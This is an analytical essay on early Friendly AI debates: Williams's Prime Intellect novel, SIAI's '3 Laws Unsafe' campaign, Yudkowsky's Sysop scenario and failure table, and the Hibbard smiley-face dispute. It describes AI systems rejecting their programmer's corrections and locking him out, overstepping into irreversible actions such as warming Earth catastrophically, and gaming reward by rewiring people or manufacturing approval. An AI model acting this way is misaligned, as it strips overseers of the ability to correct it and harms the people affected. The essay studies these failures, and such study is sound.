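If the ratio falls below one, the machine must act. The ratio for reversing the Change was once 37, and it is 4.6 when Caroline sees it. She argues to the machine that, given eternity, everybody will fall into the pleasure trap, and that anyone who does is no longer human, so the Change will take more lives than it saved. The ratio drops to 1.12. If the expected harm from reversing the Change has stayed the same, she has roughly quadrupled the machine's estimate of the harm from leaving things alone. Lawrence says he agrees with her, then asks the machine to start stimulating his own pleasure centre, and the ratio falls to 0.999.

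Caroline's argument depends on there being no time limit. Suppose each person has a 1% chance per century of falling into the trap. After 600 years, 94% of people would still be free, but after 100,000 years only about 0.004% would be. Any fixed chance above zero gives the same result in the end. Because small risks added up over eternity can outweigh everything else, the machine is easy to move from one extreme policy to its opposite. Similar reasoning led to the aliens losing their worlds.

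Lawrence had warned Caroline that the machine no longer had the resources to undo the Change. The machine breaks down while trying, and he and Caroline wake up young and naked on an Earth without buildings or other people. It has erased "about ten thousand years of civilization" along with the Change, as Lawrence complains in the next chapter.

### Williams's own diagnosis

By 2002 Williams had discovered that people were seriously planning for events like those in his novel. In *Prime Intellect and the Singularity*, he reconsidered the book in their terms, and in one crude heading he blamed a seed AI programmer for botching Friendliness. He noted that Lawrence, the novel's programmer, was working in about 1988 and knew nothing of the recent ideas about goal systems that might have prevented the lock-out.

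Williams thought the main defect was that the Three Laws do not distinguish short-term goals, which apply to a particular project, from "supergoals", which define a machine's ethics and its reason for existing. Prime Intellect has no ethical system of its own beyond satisfying people's immediate desires. He thought this might be adequate for a computer meant mainly to pass for human in conversation, but not for one with godlike power. He also blamed Lawrence, who could have installed something better and who let the machine get out of control when he might have stopped it.

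The distinction explains part of the disaster. Saving Caroline was a goal for one afternoon, but it prevented Lawrence from correcting the machine for the next six hundred years. A better design might have separated the decision about whom to treat from the decision about who may edit the rules. But sorting goals into levels would not have been enough. If Lawrence had made "allow no human to come to harm" the supergoal, Prime Intellect would still have frozen the aliens and rejected his third rule. He would also have needed a better supergoal and a reason for the machine to accept corrections to it.

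Williams also did not believe that people could be happy in a world like the one after the Change, even if it worked perfectly, so making the machine more obedient would not settle his doubt. He had known card counters who became so good at blackjack that they could hardly hide their boredom while tens of thousands of dollars an hour changed hands. He wrote that winning the first million was an adventure, but winning the second was "just a grind". He thought happiness came from accomplishing something, so it tended to fade once there was nothing left to accomplish. He was unconvinced by the suggestion that people would find fulfilment in making themselves more intelligent. The machine could rewire them to enjoy a life in which nothing changed, but he was not sure that they would still be human, or even alive.

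This changes what the novel is a counterexample to, because one could repair the definition of "human", restore Lawrence's access and spare the aliens, and still have immortal people with nothing worth doing. A few blackjack players are weak evidence about how immortal people would feel, though. Expert musicians and mathematicians often keep enjoying their work, perhaps because they can't exhaust it as a card counter can exhaust blackjack. Williams's anecdote supports the narrower claim that people who get whatever they ask for may not want it for long.

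He also offered a more generous reading of his ending. Perhaps the machine has not failed, and the empty Earth is another simulation, built because the machine finally understood that Caroline and Lawrence needed a life in which they had to struggle. It would then have learned that what people think they need is a poor guide to what they really need. That would be progress of a kind, but the machine would also have stopped taking people's word for what they wanted, and they would have no way of knowing.

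### Helpful machines that make a mistake

Prime Intellect has such complete control that nearly all its failures come from its goals. Williams's short story *Passages in the Void* (2002) is about machines with good intentions but limited power. They have cured humanity's diseases, talked humans out of war and helped some people move into space. About six thousand years after the machines were first built, an ice age begins. It would not have been much of a problem, but both the machines and the humans consider it a nuisance, so the machines warm the Earth with enormous space mirrors and greenhouse gases.

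The machines warm the Earth too much and cannot cool it as easily. The ice caps melt and the sea rises sixty metres. Without the weight of three kilometres of ice, Antarctica rises unevenly, and long lines of volcanoes open along the cracks. Soot blocks out the sun, the oceans freeze to a depth of at least a kilometre, and humanity dies out. When the eruptions stop, the machines leave the frozen planet alone for a long time for fear of making things worse. Thousands of years later, they use stored genetic records to recreate human beings on a moon far from any star.

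In his essay, Williams used the story to criticise some of the writing about the Singularity, including his own novel. However intelligent a machine is, physics limits what it can do, and unless its knowledge and control are both perfect, it will sometimes get unexpected results. He concluded that its ethics must include rules for managing risk, because the damage a mistake could do grows in proportion to the machine's power. His own story suggests that damage can grow faster than that, since a modest overshoot in temperature sets off a chain of events that no one can stop. The machines' worst decision was arguably to start at all, because they gambled with the climate of the only planet people could live on to avoid something they might have tolerated.

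These machines had good motives, but to be Friendly AIs they also needed an accurate model of the Earth's crust, or enough doubt about their model to try something smaller and easier to reverse. A better-worded law would not have helped.

### "3 Laws Unsafe"

In May 2004, SIAI announced a website campaign called "3 Laws Unsafe" to take advantage of that summer's release of *I, Robot*, Twentieth Century Fox's action film loosely based on Asimov's stories. Tyler Emerson, SIAI's new executive director, appealed in the institute's first bulletin, *The SIAI Voice*, for designers, writers and people who could get the site a high ranking in searches for the film (Emerson 2004). He acknowledged that Asimov had often explored the Laws' failures, and said the institute hoped to "advance the Asimov tradition of deconstructing the 3 Laws". SIAI wanted people to think critically and technically about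 whether rules like these could produce a moral AI.

Emerson (2004) formally announced the campaign on 15 July, the day before the film opened, in *Singularity Institute Announces "3 Laws Unsafe" Campaign*. He promised articles by several authors, weekly polls, a blog, a newsletter and a reading list on AI, brain science and nanotechnology. A forum user called Ontoplankton soon reported that the new site had several articles on possible flaws in the Laws. The campaign also asked people who were going to see the film to print and hand out flyers.

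*Asimov Laws* (2004) set out objections like those behind the campaign. A blogger had copied the encyclopaedia-style entry in May from Accelerating Future, the website of Michael Anissimov, SIAI's advocacy director. According to the entry, the Laws are too simple and too open to interpretation. "Human" and "harm" seem like basic ideas to people, who therefore overlook how much a programmer would have to supply before a machine could apply them. It also calls the Laws "adversarial" because they treat making a friendly AI like forcing an unfriendly person to behave, and assume that an AI could never become a moral agent in its own right, let alone a kinder one than its makers.

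Prime Intellect illustrates the objection about meaning well. Lawrence has to define "human", and his definition condemns 400 worlds. The novel gives less support to the complaint about coercion, because Prime Intellect does not strain against the Laws or look for ways round them. Lawrence compares them to a sex drive, because the machine obsesses over them and keeps inventing new ways to satisfy them. It cannot leave people alone because it sincerely wants to protect them.

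So SIAI's alternative needed to offer more than a machine that means well. Emerson called the Laws, as the film portrayed them, "extremely dangerous", and contrasted them with SIAI's "detailed approach" of using technical research to create "a mind that is humane in nature". Two months earlier, his own bulletin had reported that a great deal of work remained on the theory of Friendliness, and that the institute would not begin building an AI until someone had proved that the net result would be good for all of humanity. Its development team had two confirmed members, and it was looking for donors to match a $10,000 fund for Yudkowsky's living expenses. The bulletin was open about this cautious policy, but the press release compared a finished set of rules, which anyone could attack, with a theory still too incomplete to test.

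On the Extropians' mailing list in May, Mike Lorrey suggested that a sufficiently advanced AI might decide that it had become a god and that laws about robots no longer applied to it. Tymes (2004), in *"3 Laws Unsafe" by the Singularity Institute*, replied that this loophole was easy to close. If the rule referred to "this unit" instead of "a robot", it would bind the machine whatever the machine thought it was. Tymes admitted that the repaired rule would still depend on what "harm" and "human being" meant. He also recalled the plot in which the Machines remove their opponents from influential posts. The trouble there comes from extending the idea of harm to humanity as a whole, which changing the word "robot" would not prevent.

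### Were the Laws only a plot device?

Many people who knew the stories thought that SIAI was attacking something nobody had proposed. Asimov invented the Laws to generate plots, and he could hardly have written so many stories about them if they had worked. One Slashdot reader compared them to the lock in a locked-room mystery, where the author convinces you that nobody could have got in, then shows you how somebody did. The Accelerating Future entry itself began by calling the Laws a plot device. The novelist Robert J. Sawyer had already written in *On Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics* (1991) that the Laws did not guide AI research.

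The critic James Gunn described Asimov's robot stories as twenty-nine variations on a theme, and a writer looking for variations will choose rules with many ambiguities. The number of ways Asimov's robots go wrong is therefore weak evidence of how often carefully written rules would fail.

Some people did treat the Laws as a design, however. Sawyer was answering readers who thought that researchers already used them. Asimov sometimes defended them outside his fiction. He compared them to the principles behind any good tool, which should be safe, do its job and not fall apart, and he called them "the only way in which rational human beings can deal with robots". In 1993 the engineering magazine *IEEE Computer* published the first part of Clarke's *Asimov's Laws of Robotics*, a long article on what the Laws implied for information technology. Years after the SIAI campaign, Gizmodo was still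 asking AI theorists, including Ben Goertzel and the deputy director of MIRI, whether the Laws could help. A story in which a robot obeys the Laws with terrible results was a fair reply to anyone who believed that they would be enough, even if Asimov had written it to entertain.

Another Slashdot reader thought both sides were missing the point, because the stories are case studies in ethics. The stories show what follows from a rule, whether or not anyone could program it. Researchers have since taken a similar approach by testing language models on dilemmas from science fiction. Readers who objected that all software has bugs raised a different problem, because a bug might make software break the Laws, but Prime Intellect causes most of its trouble by following them.

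Simple safety rules can still be useful. According to another Slashdot comment, designers of real robots do put human safety first, but they reverse the other two laws. They would rather have a robot freeze and ignore its instructions than move unexpectedly, because an unexpected movement is much more likely to hurt someone. That works for a factory arm, which is harmless when it stops. Prime Intellect has no such safe state, because the First Law also makes it responsible for every harm it could have prevented.

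## How did the SL4 mailing list use invented scenarios?

In June 2001, three years before it publicly attacked the Three Laws, SIAI published its own alternative, Yudkowsky's nearly book-length *Creating Friendly AI*. Members of SL4 and the older Extropians list discussed it alongside rival ideas, such as Bill Hibbard's proposal for machines that learn to value human happiness. But they often argued less about the design than about a few pages near the end, where Yudkowsky imagined what a successful Friendly AI might do with the world.

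### The design in *Creating Friendly AI*

Yudkowsky ruled out safeguards that depend on an AI being stupid or misinformed, because they would fail as the AI became smarter. He did not expect force to restrain a superintelligence either, so he thought safety had to come from what the AI wanted and why it wanted it.

The design separates supergoals, which the AI values for their own sake, from subgoals, which it values only because it predicts they will lead to a supergoal. In one of his examples, taking action A has a desirability of 23.75 and not taking it 8.94, so A is better by 14.81. An event E with an 83% chance of leading to A inherits 83% of this advantage, or 12.29. If the AI learns something that lowers the value of A to 19, the value of E drops to 8.35. The values of subgoals can keep changing like this while the supergoals stay the same.

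Confusing a subgoal with a supergoal could kill people. A Friendly traffic controller clears jams because people want to get where they are going. An AI that treats clear roads as a supergoal might start running over pedestrians to speed up the traffic. Yudkowsky pictured this AI as an ordinary traffic controller "to whom it has never occurred that running over pedestrians is bad", not as a fanatic that ranks traffic above human life.

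Safeguards had to fit into the same structure. Suppose an AI normally makes 1,000 improvements to itself a day. Yudkowsky wanted it to count the improvements its programmers had not yet checked. At 50,000 it would stop improving itself and call the programmers, at 51,000 it would shut down, and at 51,050 a separate piece of code would shut it down regardless. He called a purely mechanical cut-off makeshift, because a cleverer AI would notice that something had switched it off for eight hours and might treat this as a fault to repair. A mature AI needed a reason it could accept. It valued growth because growth would make it better at being Friendly, and unchecked growth might make it worse. Lawrence never gave Prime Intellect such a reason for his third rule, and the machine rejected the rule.

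### A blob, an adding machine and a punch on the nose

Yudkowsky broke up the technical chapters with short narratives. "The Story of a Blob" takes place in a primordial sea, where a one-celled blob works best at 80 degrees Fahrenheit. A chance mutation makes its membrane pulse, so it swims at random, finds fresh food and leaves millions of descendants. It has no goal, because it would swim into a volcanic vent as readily as away from one. A later mutation makes it change direction when the water gets hotter than 83 degrees. The blob now does different things in different conditions with the same result, cooler water, which was Yudkowsky's test for goal-oriented behaviour. It still has no picture of cool water and makes no plans. Goal-oriented cognition, in which a mind compares the world it wants with the world as it is, came much later.

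He also imagined an adding machine that evolved in a world where reaching the number 67 was useful. It adds 5 to 62, 4 to 63 and 2 to 65, so an observer concludes that it is aiming at 67. But when given 61, it adds 8, because it has only separate reflexes and no mutation has yet supplied the right one for 61.

The next chapter applies the stories' lesson about where motives come from to AI, using a scenario in which someone punches a young AI in the nose. A human's fists would clench at once, but the AI has no such reflex and thinks that it had better not stand there next time. A slightly more experienced AI asks whether it should be punching itself in the nose every so often. After its programmers explain that it shouldn't, it politely asks the attacker to stop wanting AIs to be punched. To invent retaliation, it would have to understand what an enemy is and how the fear of being hit back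 changes what people do. Yudkowsky admitted that a seed AI would probably have read archives of the internet, which contain thousands of hints that humans punch back. That weakens the example a good deal, because an AI that has learned from human writing has already been exposed to human ideas about retaliation.

Yudkowsky applied the same reasoning to power. He thought humans tend to abuse power because doing so helped their ancestors leave descendants, and that a mind without that history need not share the tendency. He therefore saw no good reason why a Friendly AI should not gain power as fast as possible, provided he was right that power corrupts only humans. The blob helps to show why an AI might not inherit a taste for power, but it doesn't show that an AI would have no use for it. By Yudkowsky's own reasoning, anything that helps to achieve a supergoal inherits some of its value,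 and control over matter helps with almost everything.

### The Sysop Scenario

Yudkowsky called the hoped-for first superhuman Friendly AI the Transition Guide. He thought it would probably turn itself into a Sysop, short for system operator, and act as the operating system for all the matter in the solar system.

Yudkowsky arrived at this by looking for problems in the future of Egan's *Diaspora*, which has many independent software communities called polises. If every new superintelligence founds its own polis, sooner or later one of them will attack the rest. He compared this to flipping through a deck of cards until the ace of spades turns up. To illustrate with invented numbers, if each AI independently has a 1% chance of being an aggressor, the chance of at least one aggressor among 500 is over 99%. Perfect defences would remove this danger but create another, a "hell polis" whose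 rulers make and torture trillions of people while nobody outside can reach them.

A Sysop would prevent both because people would act on the world through it, as a program acts through an operating system. You could do whatever you liked with the matter you controlled, but if you tried to turn it into a laser aimed at somebody's house, you would get an "illegal operation" error.

Yudkowsky also described how the Sysop might arrive. The AI develops nanotechnology (machines that work on the scale of atoms) by the fastest available route. It becomes the Sysop and sweeps the Earth with tiny machines. Then it offers everyone a choice: stay on Old Earth, or upload (live on as software) with a six-billionth share of the solar system. Anyone who wanted to create a new person might first have to hand over enough computing power for that person to live on, because otherwise people could copy themselves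 into poverty within seconds.

In the design, becoming a Sysop was a subgoal that the AI would pursue only if it predicted that doing so would serve Friendliness best. If someone showed that the two problems did not exist, or that a Sysop would not help, there would be no reason to have one. Yudkowsky wrote that this was not the programmers' decision, and he ended by acknowledging that all these speculations might be fundamentally wrong.

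### The quarrel over the Sysop

Yudkowsky had not always separated the scenario from the design. In September 2000, he told Eugen Leitl, a persistent critic on the Extropians list, that the best world he could try to create was one with a Sysop "instructed to be friendly while preserving individual rights." By March 2001, Yudkowsky was saying that the Sysop was his prediction and not intrinsic to Friendliness.

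That month he also issued a "Standing Challenge" to name one concrete thing people should be able to do but a Sysop would forbid. Jim Fehlinger asked whether he could split off his own universe and leave the Sysop behind for good. He pointed out that eternity is a long time and that the Sysop might eventually go wrong, like HAL in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. Yudkowsky answered that if the arrangement broke down, a Friendly superintelligence would stop being a Sysop, and Fehlinger could leave. That answer relies on the AI recognising its own failure, which Fehlinger doubted it would do.

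In August 2001, Anders Sandberg, a Swedish transhumanist, called the Sysop an enlightened despot in a new science fiction setting. Such a ruler has to know what everybody wants, and he argued that an AI tracking this would need to handle about as much information as all of society. Brian Atkins, SIAI's co-founder, replied that a Sysop only needs to be as intelligent as the most intelligent being in its territory. He compared it to the US Constitution, which rules some things out without limiting what people build on top of it. He added that SIAI had removed nearly all references to the Sysop from its website months earlier and now spoke of a "Transition Guide". *Creating Friendly AI*, published seven weeks earlier, still had a section on the Sysop.

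Changing the Sysop's name did not settle much. When the novelist Damien Broderick tried out "Custodian" and "Steward" on SL4 that December, Yudkowsky objected that both words bring in human ideas of authority. Gordon Worley had proposed a "Unix Scenario" in which no conscious mind enforces the rules. Yudkowsky thought this version less plausible but easier to discuss calmly, because people who see a mind in charge expect it to boss them around. The next day Jeff Bone argued with Atkins, who had told him that SIAI "is not about building a Sysop" and in the same message defended the Sysop as a way of "creating the most perfect universe possible". Bone replied that nobody could define such a universe in a way that everyone would accept. He also doubted that perfect safety was possible, citing an estimate that even without disease, old age or violence, accidents would kill people after about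 600 years on average. Atkins thought that preventing even 10% of the bad things would be worth doing.

The angriest exchange came in June 2002 on the Extropians list. In *Re: fluffy funny or hungry beaver?*, Leitl (2002) objected mainly to the enforcement, whatever the rules were. If one machine controls the hardware that everybody lives on, he wrote, "absolute control and absolute enforcement is intrinsically evil". He preferred rules that people enforce on one another, because no person is omnipotent, and he did not want a man-made god to make a moral error of any size.

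Yudkowsky asked whether the laws of physics were intrinsically evil too. He saw no moral difference between a gun that will not fire at an unwilling victim and a law that threatens the gunman with prison, except that the law causes more fear and pain. But he called it "entirely evil" to adjust people's minds so that they never planned the shooting.

But a Sysop's rules, unlike the laws of physics, would come from a judgement that could be mistaken. Yudkowsky gave the example of slavery, which human law can only punish but a Sysop could make impossible. When the law protected slavery, however, slaves could escape because the authorities could not enforce it perfectly. Perfect enforcement would make a wrong rule disastrous, so Leitl's objection is strongest while the designers are still unsure of the rules. Yudkowsky answered that a Friendly AI would learn how people reason about right and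 wrong rather than a fixed list of rules, so if Leitl had a good argument, the AI ought to be able to recognise it.

He also complained that people had again confused the Sysop with Friendly AI. "I should never have raised the damn subject in the first place," he wrote, adding that he had stopped talking about it.

### When a scenario stands in for a design

About an hour earlier, Michael Roy Ames (2002), in *Re:fluffy funny or hungry beaver?*, had tried to explain the confusion. His own first reaction to the Sysop had been a sense of extreme danger. He thought Leitl and another critic had mentally "married" two separate ideas, Friendliness and the Sysop. Friendliness was a requirement meant to ensure that an AI does nothing to people without their consent. He considered the Sysop one possible future among countless others and "a great plot device for a novel". *Creating Friendly AI* presented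 the two ideas side by side and put its warning about speculation in an easily forgotten paragraph at the end of a section.

The design was also much harder to understand than the story. Leitl admitted that he did not know its details and called the document, at more than 800 kilobytes, unreadable. A computer that runs the solar system is easy to remember after one hearing. Sandberg had noticed the same problem with the future he favoured, in which disasters keep happening and people keep developing countermeasures. He conceded that it was messy and hard to analyse, and that ideas which are easy to state spread better.

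Yudkowsky's way of arguing probably made things worse. He repeatedly demanded that Leitl describe a concrete alternative future. When Leitl said he had no specific scenario, Yudkowsky replied that he would have to choose the one "fleshed out enough for its workability to be examined". Asking for detail is a sensible way to compare plans, but it favours futures that are simple enough to narrate and encourages people to treat a speculation as a plan because it is detailed.

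Still, Yudkowsky had predicted that a Friendly AI would probably become a Sysop, so anyone who believed him had good reason to judge the design by that outcome. Leitl also pointed out that building something that will make a decision is itself a decision, so the programmers remained responsible even if they left the choice to the AI. To use the Sysop as a counterexample to the design, a critic had to show that a Friendly AI would choose to become one and that the result would be bad. Yudkowsky had already made the first claim, though only as a guess, and Leitl argued for the second.

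*The Sysop and the Cassandra* (2025), a blog post by someone who heard Yudkowsky speak to an audience of five in about 2001, still presents the Sysop as his proposal. A memory that old is weak evidence of what he said, but it is consistent with his message of September 2000.

### The Friendly AI Critical Failure Table

In 2002 Yudkowsky and others also tested a scenario by acting it out, with one person playing an AI confined to a computer and another playing the gatekeeper who decided whether to release it. In *HUMOR*, Yudkowsky (2003) posted to SL4 a "Friendly AI Critical Failure Table" for the game GURPS (Generic Universal Role-Playing System). In some role-playing games, a player who fails especially badly rolls dice and looks up the consequences in a table like this.

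The accompanying rules, which a LessWrong user reposted in *Humor*, make a serious point about strategy. Characters can learn AI, which is hard, Seed AI, which is very hard, and Friendly AI, which is "Ridiculously Hard". A character who fails at AI loses only some years and money, but one who succeeds at Seed AI without having learned Friendly AI usually destroys the world. Only an exceptional success gives them a slim chance of avoiding this. An ordinary failure at Friendly AI also destroys the world. The table covers critical failures, which are stranger and often milder.

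Players roll three ten-sided dice and add them up, so results in the middle are the most common. Entry 18 comes up 7.3% of the time and entry 5 only 0.6%, but these odds come from the dice and are not anyone's estimate of what would happen. Yudkowsky did not group the entries, and some are only jokes, such as one where the AI explodes and injures anyone within 30 metres. Many of the others show how an idea that sounds like a reasonable basis for a safe AI could fail.

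| Idea that fails | Entries that break it |
|---|---|
| Give people what they ask for | 3: the AI treats every spoken request as a literal wish. 14: it grants wishes only to people who believe in it. 27: each wish requires three forms, $25 and a 30-day wait. |
| Let people decide | 5: animals, plants and machines get a vote. 13: a fair lottery picks one absolute ruler. 15: everyone gets full control at once, and war follows. 18: the AI obeys the United Nations. |
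| Learn from what people are like | 7: the AI does what each person expects. 10: it imposes one odd subculture on everybody. 12: it learns humour and becomes a practical joker. |
| Rely on the AI to keep working | 17: it announces a great transformation, and nothing seems to happen. 20: it falls silent after an hour. |
| Judge the AI by what it does to the world | 22: it works perfectly, but huge numbers of beings have suffered or died inside it. |

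In entry 5 the AI follows the will of the majority, but it counts all animals, plants and complex machines as citizens. Insects could then outvote humanity on everything. People say "the majority" without saying of whom because other people know what they mean. In Williams's novel, Lawrence defined "human" so narrowly that hundreds of alien worlds did not count, whereas the definition of "citizen" here is too broad. Advice to be more or less inclusive will not help a programmer who has no standard for who should count.

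In *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence*, Turchin and Denkenberger include a similar mistake among the ways a well-meaning AI could kill everyone. The AI might count extraterrestrials or unborn people as human and then decide that the people alive today threaten future civilisations. They call Yudkowsky's table "humorous but frightening" and mention it first in their review of earlier lists. They left the probabilities of their several dozen scenarios to future work, so they cite the table as a source of possibilities, not as evidence that any of them is likely.

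Entry 7 has the AI treat each person as that person expects it to, rather than as they want it to. Someone who expects robots to kill people, because of films, would be in serious danger. A machine that learns about people by watching them could easily confuse expectations with desires, because both guide behaviour. A man who takes an umbrella to work expects rain but would rather stay dry. *Creating Friendly AI* describes a mind with goals as having both a picture of the future it wants and a prediction of the future it will get. An AI that looked inside people's minds and acted on their predictions instead of the future they want would behave as entry 7 describes.

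In Entry 18, the AI carries out any request that a majority of the United Nations General Assembly approves. It follows the spirit as well as the letter, so a bad result can't be explained by the AI taking the wish too literally. The entry instead raises the question of who has the right to ask. Each state has one vote, whether it has ten thousand people or a billion, and some of the governments voting were never elected. A fairer vote would not have satisfied Yudkowsky, who had told Leitl that even two-thirds of all the sentient beings on Earth could make a moral mistake or have no right to impose their view. The entry also brings back Leitl's worry about enforcement. The Assembly can pass foolish resolutions today without much harm because states can ignore them, but they could not ignore this AI.

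In entry 20, the AI seems to work as intended for one hour and then stops responding. The wishes it has already granted stay in effect, so if somebody used that hour to become invulnerable or take over a country, nobody can ask the AI to undo it. *Creating Friendly AI* included stopping as a safeguard, with an AI that had improved too fast shutting down until its programmers arrived. That works while nobody depends on the AI. Turchin and Denkenberger point out that if an AI that ran the world halted, critical infrastructure, brain implants and the defences against other AIs could fail too. They consider this unlikely but think researchers have neglected it.

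Not everyone agreed that these were failures. One LessWrong reader thought several entries, including the early shutdown, sounded "genuinely awesome". SL4 members had similar disagreements when they added their own suggestions to the list's wiki. Robin Lee Powell imagined an AI that concludes the universe is a simulation and forbids all new minds, including babies, in case the extra computation leads the simulation's makers to switch it off. A member called Starglider asked whether this would be a failure at all if the AI was right. Starglider also thought every entry on the table was a possible result of coherent extrapolated volition, Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal that an AI act on what humanity would want if it were wiser and better informed. Anyone who thought the proposal was right regardless of what it produced would have to accept such a result, unless a programming error caused it.

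The LessWrong reader who liked the early shutdown thought that, of the most likely results, only entry 22 was very bad. In that entry, the AI has been conscious since its earliest training, and what the programmers thought was simple negative feedback felt to it like unbearable suffering. To understand people, it imagined them in such detail that they were real, and each of them died when it stopped imagining them. There were more than a thousand of them for every human who has ever lived. According to the entry, everything else "worked fine."

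This is a counterexample to Yudkowsky's earlier account of what matters. *Creating Friendly AI* defined Friendliness by an AI's outward behaviour and treated its inner workings as important because they produce the final results. The AI in entry 22 passes every test of its behaviour. Testing the finished machine would also be too late, because the suffering happened while it was learning. To prevent it, the programmers would have to know beforehand which computations can feel anything. A reader who thinks that no computation can will not accept the example. Turchin and Denkenberger mention "mind crime", or pain inside a computer simulation, but set it aside because they count only human extinction and the end of civilisation as catastrophes.

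## Would a highly intelligent machine really misread its goal?

Most of the ideas Yudkowsky mocked in his failure table had no particular author, but Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, published his in 2001, the same year as *Creating Friendly AI*. Yudkowsky tried to refute it with a story. Hibbard's answer, which people still argue about, was that no superintelligent machine could make the mistake in the story.

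### A machine rewarded by happiness

In *Super-intelligent Machines*, Hibbard (2001) rejected Asimov's Laws because laws are always ambiguous, and he worried about a superintelligent lawyer looking for loopholes. He wanted to give machines emotions instead, meaning the values that guide learning. An animal repeats what gets it food and avoids what causes it pain. He thought a machine should learn in the same way from human happiness.

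He proposed two stages. Fairly simple machines would first learn to recognise happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language. Engineers would then hard-wire the result into more complex machines as their innate values, so that people's happiness reinforced whatever the machine had been doing and their unhappiness discouraged it. The machine would also learn to predict future happiness and value that too. This is a form of reinforcement learning, in which a system tries things, receives a reward signal, and learns to act in ways that bring more reward.

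Hibbard anticipated some of these problems. He warned against maximising a single number such as average happiness, because the death of an unhappy person can raise it. In a made-up group of three people with happiness scores of 9, 8 and 1, the average rises from 6 to 8.5 if the third person dies. His model was a mother who values each of her children. He also thought it would be very dangerous to give the machine any interests of its own.

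Yudkowsky and Hibbard each thought the other had left the most important term undefined. In December 2002, Yudkowsky asked Hibbard what would happen if happiness turned out not to be what people really wanted, and how the design would recover from its programmers' philosophical errors. By May 2003 he was calling the design "invariably fatal" and joking that he would ban it. Hibbard (2003) replied that banning reinforcement learning would make AI safe by eliminating intelligence. That month, in *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI*, Hibbard (2003) complained that SIAI had set no rigorous standard for words like "good", "valid" and "mistaken", so a rich company could define them to suit itself.

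### Smiling faces and camouflaged tanks

In June 2006 Yudkowsky circulated a draft chapter for a book on global catastrophic risks. It quoted Hibbard's 2001 proposal as an example of technical failure, in which a program runs its code as written but the code doesn't do what the programmers think. A neural network is a program that learns by adjusting many numerical connections. Yudkowsky asked whether one that had learned to tell smiling human faces from frowning ones would put a tiny picture of a smiley face in the same category as a smiling human. If so, a superintelligence with this network as its source of values might cover the galaxy in molecular smiley faces. The machine would seem to work during development, because a weak machine can get smiles only by pleasing people, but it would go wrong once it could rearrange matter.

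Yudkowsky explained the problem with a story about tanks, which he told most fully in a later blog post, *Magical Categories*. In the story, the US Army wanted a neural network that could spot camouflaged tanks. Researchers took 100 photographs of tanks among trees and 100 of trees alone, and trained the network on half of each. The network then classified the other 100 photographs perfectly. But when the Pentagon ran its own tests, the network did no better than chance. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny days, so the network had learned to tell cloudy days from sunny ones.

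This may never have happened. In the notes to a 2012 version of his argument, Yudkowsky wrote that he could not find a first-hand report, though he considered failures of this type a major practical concern. The philosopher Colin Allen, whose commentary appeared with that version, remembered hearing the story more than 25 years earlier and thought it "hardly enlightens". We can use the anecdote to explain a mechanism even if somebody made it up, but not to estimate how often the mechanism causes trouble.

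Many different rules can fit the same labelled examples. A black-and-white picture with *n* pixels can take 2ⁿ forms. A rule for recognising smiles must classify each form as a smile or not, so there are 2^(2ⁿ) possible rules. A picture of only four pixels has 16 forms and 65,536 possible rules. If somebody labels ten of the 16 forms, 64 rules still fit every label but differ in how they classify the other six. Yudkowsky's example used pictures of 256 by 256 pixels, and no realistic number of labels would narrow the choice to one rule.

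A learner must therefore prefer some rules to others, a tendency researchers call its inductive bias. This bias usually works well enough for new pictures that resemble the old ones. But training pictures of smiles, frowns, cats and boats don't determine whether a molecular smiley face counts as a smile. People see at once that it shouldn't, partly because they know what they want the machine to do.

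### Hibbard's three answers

Hibbard wrote to Yudkowsky within days. He complained that the chapter confused his idea with the army's, assumed a poor implementation, and ignored the improved version he had published in 2004.

On the first point, Hibbard argued in *Reply to AIRisk* (2006) that reinforcement learning is a framework for separating an AI's motives from its means of achieving them. Many different algorithms fit that framework, he said, even evolution, so the failure of one primitive network could not show that they all fail. Yudkowsky replied that the trouble affects learning from labelled examples in general, and that a network the size of a galaxy could have made the same mistake with the same photographs. He added that Hibbard had not produced an algorithm that avoided it. Nobody could fairly have expected Hibbard to know in 2006 how to build a superintelligence, but if the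 safety of his design depended on an algorithm nobody had invented, he hadn't shown that it was safe.

Hibbard's second answer, the one that lasted, was that Yudkowsky's story required a machine intelligent enough to control the galaxy but too unintelligent to tell a tiny smiley face from a human being.

Yudkowsky answered that telling two things apart is different from classifying them the way somebody wants. Any computer can tell that two photographs differ by comparing their pixels, but neither photograph has a tag marking it as a good example. If the army had wanted a weather detector, it could have supplied the same photographs with the same labels, and been dismayed when a slightly different program learned to find tanks. Hibbard accepted that "classify in the same way humans do" was better wording than his own. He still thought the problem could be solved, because people agree closely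 enough on classifications to understand one another, and a machine rewarded for agreeing with them would learn to do so. In his view, humans very clearly agree that a molecular smiley face is not a human.

That was also the idea behind his 2004 version, which has two layers of learning processes. The first learns to recognise humans and their happiness, and is rewarded when the people it currently recognises agree with it. The second learns how to act, and is rewarded for happiness as the first has learned to define it. Because the first layer never stops learning, people can keep correcting it as the world changes.

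Yudkowsky saw no relevant difference. He imagined the AI mass-producing things that its recogniser accepted as programmers saying "Yes, that's happiness!" about hydrogen atoms, which are easy to make. The second layer improves the design as long as agreement can come only from people, but a machine that can manufacture agreement no longer needs them. The design is also partly circular, because the humans the machine already recognises help decide what it will recognise as human. Caroline found much the same circularity in Prime Intellect's definition of a person.

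### What the smiley faces refuted

During the 2006 exchange, Hibbard repudiated hard-wiring the recogniser and said he would intervene if anybody tried to build a superintelligence from his 2001 paper. But he did not accept the smiley faces as the reason. Hibbard (2012), in *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column*, admitted to a different mistake: the AI would maximise its reward by modifying people so that they were easier to satisfy. He thought this mistake made the smiley argument moot.

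A member of the mailing list had raised this problem in June 2006, asking whether Hibbard had read *The Metamorphosis of Prime Intellect* and arguing that an AI with his values would find people's pleasure centres and leave them switched on. Hibbard (2006) replied that one form of happiness differs from drug-induced ecstasy, and cited psychologists' distinction between hedonic happiness (pleasure) and eudaimonic happiness (closer to living well). This distinction gives the machine a better target, but it doesn't stop the machine from altering people until they fit it. In *Magical Categories*, Yudkowsky also granted Hibbard a recogniser that labelled every human expression exactly as Hibbard would. Yudkowsky argued that a superintelligence would then wire people's faces into permanent smiles and start copying them.

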